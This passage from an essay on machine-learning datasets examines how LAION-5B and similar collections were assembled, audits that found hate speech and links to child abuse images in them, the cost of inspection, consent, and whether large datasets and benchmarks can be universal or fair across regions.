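Interviews can show what dataset creators gave up and why, which published papers rarely do. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators by teleconference between July and September 2022. They began with the most-cited current datasets and found people through personal contacts and referrals. Two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and the rest were with people in Australia, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Most interviewees worked at universities or non-profits, since company employees were generally reluctant to talk. Orr and Crawford say the sample isn't representative,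 and they didn't set out to interview annotators or the people whose data the datasets contain.

Four pressures came up in every interview, and the first was scale. Julian McAuley, who made a dataset of Amazon reviews, recalled first asking how big it could possibly be. Several creators believed that a large enough dataset would drown out its low-quality material. One of the makers of C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers filtered to train a language model, was less comfortable with size: "At some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit", especially by hand.

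Limited resources also affected how datasets were made. The makers of a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture had wanted equal numbers of men and women but recorded more men. To balance the dataset, they could have paid to recruit more women or deleted recordings of men that they had already paid for. They were short of time and money, and one of them said, "we didn't want to throw out data that we'd already collected". At Common Crawl, the non-profit whose monthly copies of the web underlie C4 and many other datasets, only one person had the technical skills to produce the releases, and that person put off large problems in favour of quick fixes.

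Creators also relied on shortcuts, such as treating publication as proof of quality. A maker of TweetEval, a benchmark assembled from existing collections, said the team hadn't checked those collections for bias because most had already been published. Finally, it was unclear who was accountable. Nine people worked on the model that C4 was built for, and none of them was in charge of the data. Creators tended to assign responsibility to company lawyers or to whoever downloaded the dataset, although Common Crawl's engineer saw no practical way to enforce its terms of use.

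Dataset makers have a reason to emphasise constraints over choices when they discuss flaws in their own work, so their budget explanations deserve some caution. Admissions against their own interest are more credible. McAuley called privacy and consent "real concerns" for scraped data but said the team hadn't thought much about them, "or maybe we never would have done this in the first place". Jenia Jitsev of LAION-5B stated the team's priority outright, saying it was "less worried about the bias amplification" because it was trying to reproduce earlier results.

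### How LAION-5B was assembled

LAION-5B is the best case for testing whether size makes up for lack of inspection, because it is enormous and its makers published it. LAION, a German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, wanted to reproduce CLIP, a model from OpenAI that had learned to match pictures with text from 400 million examples. OpenAI released the model but not the data. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built a public substitute:

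1. They searched Common Crawl's copies of web pages for images with alt-text, the short description that a web page supplies in case an image can't be displayed.
2. Software guessed the language of each text.
3. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.
4. The team discarded texts of fewer than five characters, very small image files and some redundant or suspicious images.
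5. CLIP itself scored how well each remaining image matched its text, and the team dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and others below 0.26.

The last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. No one looked at more than a sample. At the stated speed, the downloads would take about four to six months.

LAION published links to images and their descriptions, not the images themselves. It used software to tag images classified as pornographic (about 3%) or otherwise offensive. It left these images in the dataset so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Their paper also lists Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, among the dataset's successful uses.

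### Whether size drowns out bad data

A larger dataset reduces some, but not all, of the errors caused by bad data. Suppose a model estimates from n examples how strongly a word is associated with a kind of picture. Its average squared error is roughly b² + σ²/n, where σ² measures random noise and b is systematic bias. Captions that are wrong in unrelated ways add to the noise, and going from 400 million examples to 2.3 billion cuts σ²/n to about a sixth. But if web pages consistently pair a slur with pictures of one group, that contributes to b, and collecting more pages of the same kind makes the estimate more consistent but no less biased.

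The accuracy results fit the optimistic half of this argument. When Schuhmann and colleagues trained two copies of a model with equal computing power, the copy trained on LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs classified 75.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 73.9% for the copy trained on LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller release. But both datasets had been through the CLIP filter, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger dataset would improve accuracy without filtering.

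Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B for *Into the LAION's Den* (2023). The detector flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, so the larger size did not dilute the flagged content. They report a rise of nearly 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. In absolute terms, the increase is about 46 captions in every 100,000. At these rates, the larger dataset would contain roughly 8 million flagged captions and the smaller one 1.2 million.

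The audit is good evidence that the larger dataset has a higher share of flagged captions, but much weaker evidence that size caused it. LAION also relaxed its CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two releases, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that the expansion drew on worse parts of the web. They used only one detector, and only on captions. The detector gave a hatefulness score of 0.9 to a headline about government spending going to "Illegal Immigrants", which some readers would call hostile politics rather than hate speech. They also found that LAION's image-based tags miss hateful text. The detector flagged 0.24% of the captions on images tagged as safe, and filtering by those tags alone would keep these captions in the dataset.

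Counting captions also doesn't show what a model learns from them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a later result from Birhane's group on models trained on both datasets. With the larger dataset, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while some smaller models became less likely to do so. More data didn't remove the problem, but its effect depended on the model.

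### The abuse images

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to images known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel relied mainly on hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints for images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, but a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel compared the hashes with databases kept by child-protection organisations, then used classifiers and a search for similar images to find new candidates. According to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content.

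The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside bodies validated 1,008, as 404 Media reported. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the search covered more than 32 million entries and that the researchers thought the total was probably a significant undercount. Thiel chose those entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, because LAION's own software had rated them as likely to be unsafe, so the search could miss images that the software had wrongly rated as safe. It could also miss many that no organisation had yet catalogued. Nor can it establish exactly which images a given model was trained on, because the dataset consists of links, which can stop working. And since the team scanned only LAION, as Fortune (2023) noted, the finding doesn't show that LAION is worse than other collections.

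LAION withdrew its datasets at once. It complained, with some justification, that it had heard about the study from a journalist one day before publication. LAION (2024) describes the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which came out that August with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION matched hashes of its images and links against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection bodies, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, plus about 3,100 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. Human Rights Watch provided 399 links to pictures that might expose children's private information, and LAION removed the matching images too. A stricter release also drops images tagged as probably pornographic, bringing the total removed to 176 million.

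LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images. Many of the links are probably dead, so the number of live ones is likely to be lower, but 2,236 is an upper bound only for material on the lists. LAION's own figures show that the two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the links turned up only through Thiel's hashes. Without those hashes, the same reasoning would have produced an upper bound about half as large.

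In terms of Tronto's phases, the failure was mainly one of competence. According to a 404 Media report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew such images might be in the data. They also took some responsibility by writing filters before release, but the filters didn't work well enough. Thiel told Fortune that the dataset's makers seemed to be enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures. LAION now accepts that the best current filters can't guarantee protection on their own, and recommends that other dataset makers obtain hash lists from child-protection bodies.

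Stanford had recommended that distributors withdraw image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but this happened slowly and only for some models. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 of the model from a popular download site around the time the cleaned dataset was re-released. LAION has gone on to larger projects, and its *News & releases* announces an open dataset of 13 million hours of video.

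The 1,008 links make up 0.000017% of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, far too few to move an average accuracy score. But the dataset's size does not reduce the harm to a child in one of the linked pictures.

### What it would cost to look

People often say that such datasets are too large to inspect. Looking at each of 5.85 billion images for one second would take about 1.6 million hours, or roughly 800 people working full time for a year. At $15 an hour, that would cost some $24 million. The table shows the cost of inspecting fewer images.

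| What someone looks at for one second each | Hours | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 5.85 billion images | 1,625,000 | $24.4 million |
| The 176 million images removed from the stricter re-release | 49,000 | $730,000 |
| A random sample of 100,000 images | 28 | $420 |

In one second, a reviewer can notice an obviously pornographic picture, but can't read a long caption, check a licence or judge whether a label is fair. Spending ten seconds on each picture would raise the total cost to $244 million.

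Rarer problems require larger samples to detect. At the rate Birhane and colleagues found, a random sample of 100,000 captions would contain about 340 that their detector flags, which is plenty for estimating the share. The validated abuse images were about one in 5.8 million, so a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain none. Hash matching is a much better way to find these images. It also spares people from viewing them, which is distressing and, in many places, illegal.

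LAION's volunteers could not have paid $24 million. It is less clear that Stability AI couldn't have, since it helped fund LAION-5B, used it for Stable Diffusion, and raised about $100 million in October 2022. C4's nine-person team couldn't read its whole dataset, but the team worked at Google, which could have paid for more inspection. Low rewards for data work may help explain why nobody there had that job. LAION also chose the size of its dataset, since nothing forced it to publish 5.85 billion pairs before it had checked the first 400 million.

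Some checks cost little for anyone. LAION had computed hashes of all its images in early 2023, to protect users against someone swapping the picture behind a link, and it already had a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation. It could have compared those hashes with the foundation's list months before Thiel's report. That would have caught little, because the list eventually yielded only 18 matches, but a similar arrangement with the Canadian centre would have yielded 1,129. For this check, LAION lacked a working relationship with the right organisation more than it lacked money.

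Software can also label an entire dataset. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* releases annotations for all of LAION-400M, so 400 million images are not too many to inspect automatically, though automatic labels introduce their own errors. Birhane and colleagues point out that even automated inspection takes resources. The English part of LAION-5B needs 6.2 terabytes of storage before any analysis starts, and they argue that assembling such a dataset costs less than auditing it. Whoever publishes an unchecked dataset therefore shifts much of the cost to outsiders. Auditing LAION's video collection would be more expensive still, since watching all of it once at normal speed would cost $195 million at the same wage.

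### Consent

Asking permission is the part of care that takes the most additional work as a dataset grows. Sony obtained the subjects' consent for FHIBE, a set of about 10,000 photographs, which shows that a company can do this on a small scale. Nobody has done anything comparable for billions of pictures. Makers of scraped datasets have instead relied on substitutes, each narrower than consent.

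One substitute for consent is the licence. Orr and Crawford report that a creator of YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo site Flickr, thought the team could publish pictures because the people who uploaded them had chosen Creative Commons licences. Such a licence settles some copyright questions, but it doesn't show that the photographer foresaw machine learning, and the person in the photograph usually had no say in the licence.

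Some company lawyers insisted on publishing links instead of images, Orr and Crawford were told, so that people could withdraw a picture by deleting it from the web. This protects anyone who knows about the dataset, but it doesn't reach copies that others have already downloaded, and it leaves the work of removal to the person pictured. It also makes other kinds of care harder. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that cleaning an open dataset is difficult when no central authority hosts the data.

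The third substitute is a website's permission to crawl it, usually expressed in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may copy. In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, studied 14,000 web domains that supply major text datasets. In one year, new restrictions closed off about 5% of all the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. If sites' terms of service are also counted, 45% of C4 came from sites that now restrict crawling. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

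These figures show that many site owners object, but not what the people who wrote the text want. A forum can forbid crawling and then sell its members' posts to an AI company. The restrictions also don't undo earlier collection. C4 dates from 2019 and still includes pages from sites that have since restricted crawling. And because the restrictions apply to everyone, a university that starts collecting today may find less than a company that scraped the same sites years ago and kept its copy.

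### The case for cheap data

Defenders of efficiency can argue that if LAION had been more careful, there would probably have been no public dataset the size of LAION-5B in 2022. Human labelling had produced public image-text datasets of 330,000 and about 5 million examples, while companies trained on private collections of up to 6.6 billion. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that this gap was concentrating research in a few industrial laboratories. With LAION's data, researchers outside those laboratories built models that came close to CLIP and beat it in some tests. They also got about 60 times as many non-English examples as the largest earlier multilingual collection contained.

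Openness also made the criticism possible. Birhane and colleagues say that audits like theirs depend on access to the dataset, and nobody outside OpenAI could run the same tests on CLIP's training data. Any comparison of known faults will therefore make open datasets look worse than secret ones.

The claim about poorer groups needs some qualification, because training a model is expensive even when the data is free. Schuhmann and colleagues used between 128 and 400 specialised processors on a supercomputer to train their CLIP-style models. Orr and Crawford conclude that the benefits go mostly to organisations with the resources to use such data, especially companies. That seems too sweeping, since a small laboratory can download a model that somebody else trained on LAION, although free links alone aren't enough for it to train a competing model from scratch.

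Large models also need more data than any team could gather with present methods if it had to ask everyone first, but that doesn't mean they need every page they can reach. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained fairly small language models (1.5 billion adjustable parameters) with and without the websites that had opted out of crawling by January 2025. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge. The models got worse in specialised areas such as biomedicine when the data excluded major publishers, so respecting refusals harms performance most where a few owners hold much of the best material.

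## Universality and contextuality

Low cost is one reason to scrape everything within reach. Another is universality, the hope that one large enough collection will serve everyone, so that nobody has to decide in advance who or what it is for. Dataset makers who prefer contextuality specify the intended users and uses at the start, and accept that the dataset may be of little help elsewhere.

People who call a dataset universal, or "general-purpose", can mean three different things:

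- Coverage: the dataset holds a fair sample of everything.
- Shared categories: its labels make sense everywhere and pick out the same things.
- General ability: a model's score on it measures something broad, such as the ability to see or to understand language.

A dataset with good coverage can still have labels that don't fit everything in it. Photographs of homes in every country would give good coverage, but the label "kitchen" would fit badly where a family cooks and sleeps in one room. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a good test of a model either. Zhao and colleagues describe a well-known set of questions about pictures on which a model could score highly without using the pictures, by answering "yes" whenever a question began "Do you see a ...".

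The claim about categories gets the least attention, perhaps because the labels look ordinary. In *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, Smits and Wevers (2022) examined six widely cited image benchmarks, including ImageNet. They found that the makers chose categories that seemed useful, that they could download pictures of, and that a short text could name unambiguously. No general idea of the visual world guided the choice. Something that few people upload pictures of, or that has no neat English name, is therefore less likely to become a category, however common it is.

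### Whether a test can measure general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, attack the claim about general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. After many rooms Grover reaches a door marked "Everything Else", and it leads outside. Their main cases are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks on which researchers began scoring language models in 2018. The argument runs roughly like this:

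1. Researchers treat high scores on a few benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI.
2. A score is evidence of a general ability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures.
3. Every dataset is finite, and particular people collected it at a particular time for particular reasons.
4. The makers of the leading benchmarks chose tasks largely from what was available, without a theory of what seeing or understanding language consists of.
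5. A high score therefore shows skill at those tasks, and doesn't by itself show progress towards the general ability.

The third premise proves little on its own, because an examiner can learn something about how a person drives from a test that covers a few streets on one afternoon. But the examiner picks manoeuvres that all drivers need, whereas GLUE's makers mostly gathered existing datasets, so the fourth premise matters more. Paullada and colleagues, the same five researchers, borrow a useful standard from the linguist David Schlangen. Success on a task meant to reveal an ability must depend on capacities that can be defined without mentioning the task and that carry over to other tasks.

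Some well-known tests failed that standard. Paullada and colleagues report that models did quite well on tests of reasoning and reading comprehension even after researchers removed part of each question, leaving a person able to do little more than guess. Other models still found the "right" answers in passages whose words had been scrambled. These results are evidence against those particular tests, and a better-designed test might meet the standard.

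Defenders of general benchmarks usually argue that they make progress comparable. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), who are critics themselves, set out this case fairly in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. Government funders introduced shared benchmarks after the slump in AI research of the 1980s to find out what their grants had produced. One agreed score lets a field see quickly which methods work, without waiting for peer review. A rich laboratory can pay for the data once, and everyone else can use it. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, add that a well-studied test is a sensible step before trying a system in an expensive or dangerous setting.

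This is a good argument for shared tests, but a shared test doesn't have to be general. Researchers can compare methods on any test, even one made up entirely of fish, as long as they use the same one for all of them. A defence of general tests also needs the claim that a method which wins on ImageNet tends to win elsewhere. This claim has some support, since the kind of neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 went on to take over most of computer vision. Raji and colleagues object to how people describe benchmarks and what they conclude from them, so they could accept nearly all of this defence. The remaining disagreement is about how far gains on one test carry over to others, which researchers can measure.

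### A few datasets from a few institutions

If everybody uses the same tests, it matters who made them. Koch and colleagues counted how often research papers from 2015 to 2020 used each dataset, with the help of Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one:

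G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. To give an idea of what that means, five datasets that papers used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times would score exactly 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 in five years, though less in language research than elsewhere. Across the whole catalogue, more than half of 43,140 uses were of datasets from just twelve institutions, most of them Western. (A "use" is one paper using one dataset, so a paper can count several times.)

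Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. In the median vision task, about 72% of dataset use involved data made for a different task, compared with 27% in language research. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their models on a dataset designed for that purpose. For most tasks, researchers had created more new datasets than they had borrowed, but they used the new ones less.

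Koch and colleagues give innocent reasons for some of this. A benchmark needs many users before anyone knows whether it is good, and very few institutions have access to some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. They also suggest a less innocent reason, that researchers gain more credit for a good result on a famous dataset than on an obscure one that fits the problem better. Their figures can't separate these explanations, and come from a partly crowdsourced catalogue that stops in 2021.

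The study does show that a dataset can become "universal" because enough people adopt it, without anyone having shown that it is. The priorities of its funders may spread with it. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets, and those four accounted for a third of all use.

### Early tests across countries and incomes

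Critics began measuring coverage by checking where the photographs came from. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, a similar collection from Google. By their estimate, about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 3% from China and India combined, where more than a third of the world's people live. A model trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

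Shankar and colleagues were lenient toward the datasets' makers. They wrote that the datasets had specific purposes and that problems arose when other people later adopted them for something else. That defense is fair to makers who state a purpose and its limits, but it is weaker for ImageNet, whose makers had advertised the most comprehensive coverage of the image world.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six finished recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, with each household's income attached. All six did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500.

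They suggest two causes. Some objects look different from one country to another, as dish soap does, and some appear in unfamiliar surroundings, like a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) breaks down the differences between poorer and richer homes. Nappies and radios differed most in colour and shape, among other things, and toilet paper in colour, background and the angle of the picture. Roofs differed most in type, which is partly a problem of categories, because more pictures of thatch will help a model only if its makers have decided that thatch and tile belong under one label.

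### Whether more pictures even things out

The best evidence in favour of collecting on a huge scale comes from researchers at Meta. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained a family of models called SEER on a billion random public Instagram pictures, without filtering or balancing them, though they excluded users in the European Union for legal reasons. A sample of the pictures came from 192 countries. SEER learned without labels, by predicting how differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture would be grouped. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the labelled ImageNet contest images. They then trained all the models briefly on 108 types of object and tested them on Dollar Street, counting an answer as right if it was among a model's top five guesses.

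The accuracies below are theirs. The last two columns follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| Model | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Gap in points | Errors in poorest homes for each error in richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 48.3% | 77.9% | 29.6 | 2.3 |
| SEER, same design and size | 59.5% | 86.0% | 26.5 | 2.9 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 3.0 |

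Every group gained, and the poorest homes gained the most. Goyal and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 24% for low incomes and 11% for high ones. In percentage points, the difference is a more modest 11.4 against 8.7. The gap between rich and poor shrank by about three points and remained very large, and making the model bigger did nothing further to close it. Counted by errors, the results became less even, because mistakes fell by about a fifth in the poorest homes and by well over a third in the richest. (These gaps are wider than the one DeVries and colleagues found, but the two teams used different models, income bands and lists of objects, so the difference doesn't show a trend.)

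SEER did much better on faces. Given a photograph of a person, the researchers looked for the most similar face in a large collection and checked whether it had the same gender label. The ImageNet model was right 24 percentage points more often for men than for women, and the largest SEER model only 2 points more often. In another test, however, the same SEER model applied a label such as "face" or "people" to 93% of darker-skinned women but only 57% of darker-skinned men. The researchers suspect this is because of Instagram's larger share of pictures of women.

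The comparison also changes several things at once. SEER learned from nearly 800 times as many pictures as the ImageNet model, from a different source and by a different method. The method alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because a model that learned from ImageNet by SEER's method did worse than the ordinary ImageNet model in the face test. But the researchers report no such comparison for household objects. They also didn't try a billion pictures from one country, which would have separated the effect of size from that of variety.

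Later work agrees only in part. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), also mostly from Meta, tested 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* On Dollar Street, ResNet, an older type of network, was on average 14.5 points more accurate for Europe than for Africa, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17 points. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a model that gets most pictures wrong everywhere has little room for a gap. On GeoDE, a newer collection of 40 kinds of object from six world regions, the gaps were smaller, at 5 and 6.5 points, and accuracy for Europe and Africa improved at similar rates.

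Richards and colleagues also provide evidence that bears on the dispute over general tests. Models that did better on ImageNet very reliably did better on Dollar Street, but each extra point on ImageNet went with only about half a point on Dollar Street. On the field's usual tests of robustness, such as recognising objects in sketches, it went with 1.4 points. Progress on ImageNet therefore does carry over to recognising household objects around the world, but much less than the field's own tests suggested.

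### What happens when makers keep only English

Many makers of image-text datasets discard every picture whose caption isn't in English. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect of this filtering. They trained CLIP-style models in three versions, each on 10 billion examples: English captions only, captions in all languages, and all captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times to see how much results varied by chance. This comparison is much better controlled than the SEER one because the method and the amount of training stay the same.

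| Test (share correct) | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding a picture's caption (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only models mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto. They also did worst on poor households, with a gap of 32.5 points between the lowest and highest incomes, compared with 27.4 for models trained on translated captions. Without translation, the extra pictures barely improved the average on Dollar Street, probably because the test's labels are in English.

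A laboratory that chose between these datasets by their ImageNet scores would choose the English one without learning what it had lost. This is the strongest geographic evidence for Raji and colleagues' argument, and it qualifies the reliable link that Richards and colleagues found. ImageNet is a fair guide to the direction of progress elsewhere when researchers mostly vary a model's design and size, but it can point in the wrong direction when they vary whose pictures are in the training data.

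Pouget and colleagues partly avoided this tradeoff by training models on the translated worldwide data and then briefly on English examples. These models matched the ImageNet score of models trained only on English data and identified up to 45.9% of landmarks correctly, keeping about two of the nearly six percentage points gained from worldwide data.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on 100 billion picture-text pairs with models trained on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion of those pairs, giving every model the same total amount of training. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on familiar tests such as ImageNet, but they report substantial gains on tests of cultural diversity. They conclude that data on this scale is vital for inclusive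 systems.

The paper's figures suggest a narrower conclusion. The largest model's big gains were in guessing which country or region a picture came from, which is a different task from recognizing, say, the stove in it. On Dollar Street, its accuracy at guessing the location rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, while its accuracy at naming the object rose from 51.4% to 52.6%. Object naming hardly improved at all on GeoDE. The 90 billion additional examples also had no effect on stereotyped links between gender and occupation.

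Smaller, deliberate changes helped some groups more. Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven languages, among them Telugu, Swahili and Maori, from as little as 0.001% of the data to 1% each. Results for those languages improved significantly, with little harm to results for the others. Filtering the image-text pairs with CLIP, as LAION had done, made the data less culturally diverse, even at 100 billion examples. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative pictures, which cut regional gaps in performance by more than two-thirds.

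These studies are good evidence that training on data from more of the world usually helps a model recognise more of it, and that discarding most of the world's languages harms performance. They are poor evidence that a dataset or its categories can be universal. Instagram is a very large source of images, but it includes only what users chose to post in public, and it has few users in China, where the government blocks it. The researchers also did not test whether the categories hold everywhere, because they had matched Dollar Street's objects to ImageNet's classes before scoring the models. All these studies concern models that classify or match pictures, so they do not show whether the chat assistants to which people now show their photographs have the same gaps.

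### What "diverse" could mean

Makers often defend a broad dataset by calling it diverse, a word that can mean many things. Zhao and colleagues found datasets described as having diverse weather because they covered nine kinds, and another because it covered three. The makers of one collection of crowd scenes argued that its large number of images made it diverse. This confuses size with variety, since a million photographs from one webcam would also be a large dataset.

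Zhao and colleagues propose treating diversity in datasets the way social scientists treat intelligence or poverty, as something researchers cannot observe directly and must define before measuring. Dataset makers would first state what should vary, such as the objects, the people shown or the annotators' backgrounds. They would then choose an indicator, such as the number of countries or a scale of skin tones. Finally, they would check whether collecting the data again gives similar results, whether the indicator agrees with other measures of the same thing, and whether it is uncorrelated with measures of unrelated things. Nearly half the makers they studied relied instead on a model's performance, which is a poor substitute because a model can improve by learning a shortcut.

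Zhao and colleagues use the example of Segment Anything, Meta's collection of 11 million photographs with outlines around the objects. Its makers wanted variety in countries, incomes and objects. They measured the complexity of an object's shape as 1 minus its area divided by the area of the smallest outline without dents that contains it. A plate scores about 0, and a bicycle much higher. Zhao and colleagues think this measure works well. The measure of country is less reliable, because software inferred it from place names in captions, and "Georgia" could be a country or an American state. Labelling photographs by country also hides the differences within each country.

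One general measure, the Vendi Score, estimates how many really different items a dataset contains. It starts with a table K of the similarity between every two of the n items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n (numbers that summarise how the items cluster), the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The diversity score is 1 for a hundred copies of one photograph and 10 for a set containing ten copies each of ten unrelated photographs. It depends on measures of similarity that usually come from another model. If that model learned mainly from Western homes and can't tell two kinds of cooking stove apart, the score will count them as one. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues recommend trying several models. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* avoids some of the confusion by stating that it measures diversity only in the content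 of the data and the demographics of the people in it.

This approach lets people test a claim that a dataset is broad, but it can't make the dataset universal. Somebody still has to choose what should vary, and Zhao and colleagues think no dataset can vary in every respect. They would rather have dataset makers choose the few respects that matter for a stated task, which is a step towards contextuality.

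### Three hard cases

A dataset made for a particular context still needs a boundary. A dataset for recognising live fish, for example, should show fish in the water and light where the cameras will be, and it doesn't need images of unrelated subjects. But pictures from one boat's camera in one season may be useless on the next boat, so a maker who says only that the dataset is "for fisheries" is still making a universal claim on a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues praise the makers of iNat2021, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, for being open about how they set their boundary. They included species that enough people had observed often enough within a year, and admitted that "enough" was arbitrary.

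A fisheries agency can also pursue both universality and contextuality by starting with a model trained on billions of general pictures and adapting it with a few thousand of its own. Goyal and colleagues similarly adapted the SEER model to other tasks with much smaller datasets. Context is most useful in the last stage of training and in testing, where a mismatch with the real task does the most damage.

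A dataset for an airport gate that compares passengers' faces with their passports needs people of every age and origin, because nearly anyone may use the gate, but only a narrow range of cameras, lighting and poses. Existing test data can cover too few kinds of people or fail to match the conditions at the gate. Longjohn and colleagues point out that a well-known face-recognition test, run by the US standards agency NIST, includes data from a US archive of Mexican visas, and they doubt that results on it transfer to face recognition in general. Photographs taken for official documents may be closer to what a passport gate handles than celebrity pictures from the web, but the visa archive covers a small part of the travelling public.

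Average accuracy is a bad guide here because it can hide a higher error rate in a small group. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gate wrongly rejects 1% of most passengers but 5% of a group that makes up a twentieth of the traffic. The overall error rate is 1.2%, which seems low. But out of 100,000 passengers, the gate stops 1,200 by mistake, and 250 of them, more than a fifth, belong to that small group. Whichever value guided the dataset, the airport can discover this disparity only by testing groups separately. Even if a dataset fits the gate perfectly, whether the airport should scan faces at all remains a separate question.

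The third case is the translation of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. OpenAI has published professional translations of it in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Translation is reasonable for chemistry, since the right answers are the same everywhere. But another subject is US foreign policy, and the Swahili version of those questions is still about the United States rather than East Africa.

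Pouget and colleagues found the same problem in an image dataset. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 photographs for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. It tests whether a model can handle a language, but it is a poor test of whether the model knows how people who speak that language live. When the researchers used the English captions, or English translations of the others, they found no significant difference between models trained on English-only data and those trained on worldwide data, although the models differed clearly on landmarks. Most of the non-Western pictures seemed to be tourists' snapshots, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

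MaRVL, a set of pictures and statements in five languages, takes the opposite approach. Native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose both the concepts and the images, which is a step towards datasets that communities build for themselves. But this makes scores harder to compare across languages. The Swahili and Turkish parts contain different things, so a lower score in Swahili could mean that the model is worse at Swahili or that the concepts are harder. Comparing two models on the same part avoids this problem. When Pouget and colleagues did so, worldwide data helped with the Indonesian, Mandarin and Turkish concepts but made little difference to the Swahili and Tamil ones, which the average for all five languages would not have shown.

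## What counts as high-quality text

People who build language models start from much the same web pages as the makers of LAION-5B, discard most of the text, and usually call the rest "high-quality". Much of the discarded text is junk by almost anyone's standard, such as menus, spam and broken code. But critics object that quality filters also remove ordinary writing because it doesn't resemble the examples the filters' makers had in mind.

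### From web page to training data

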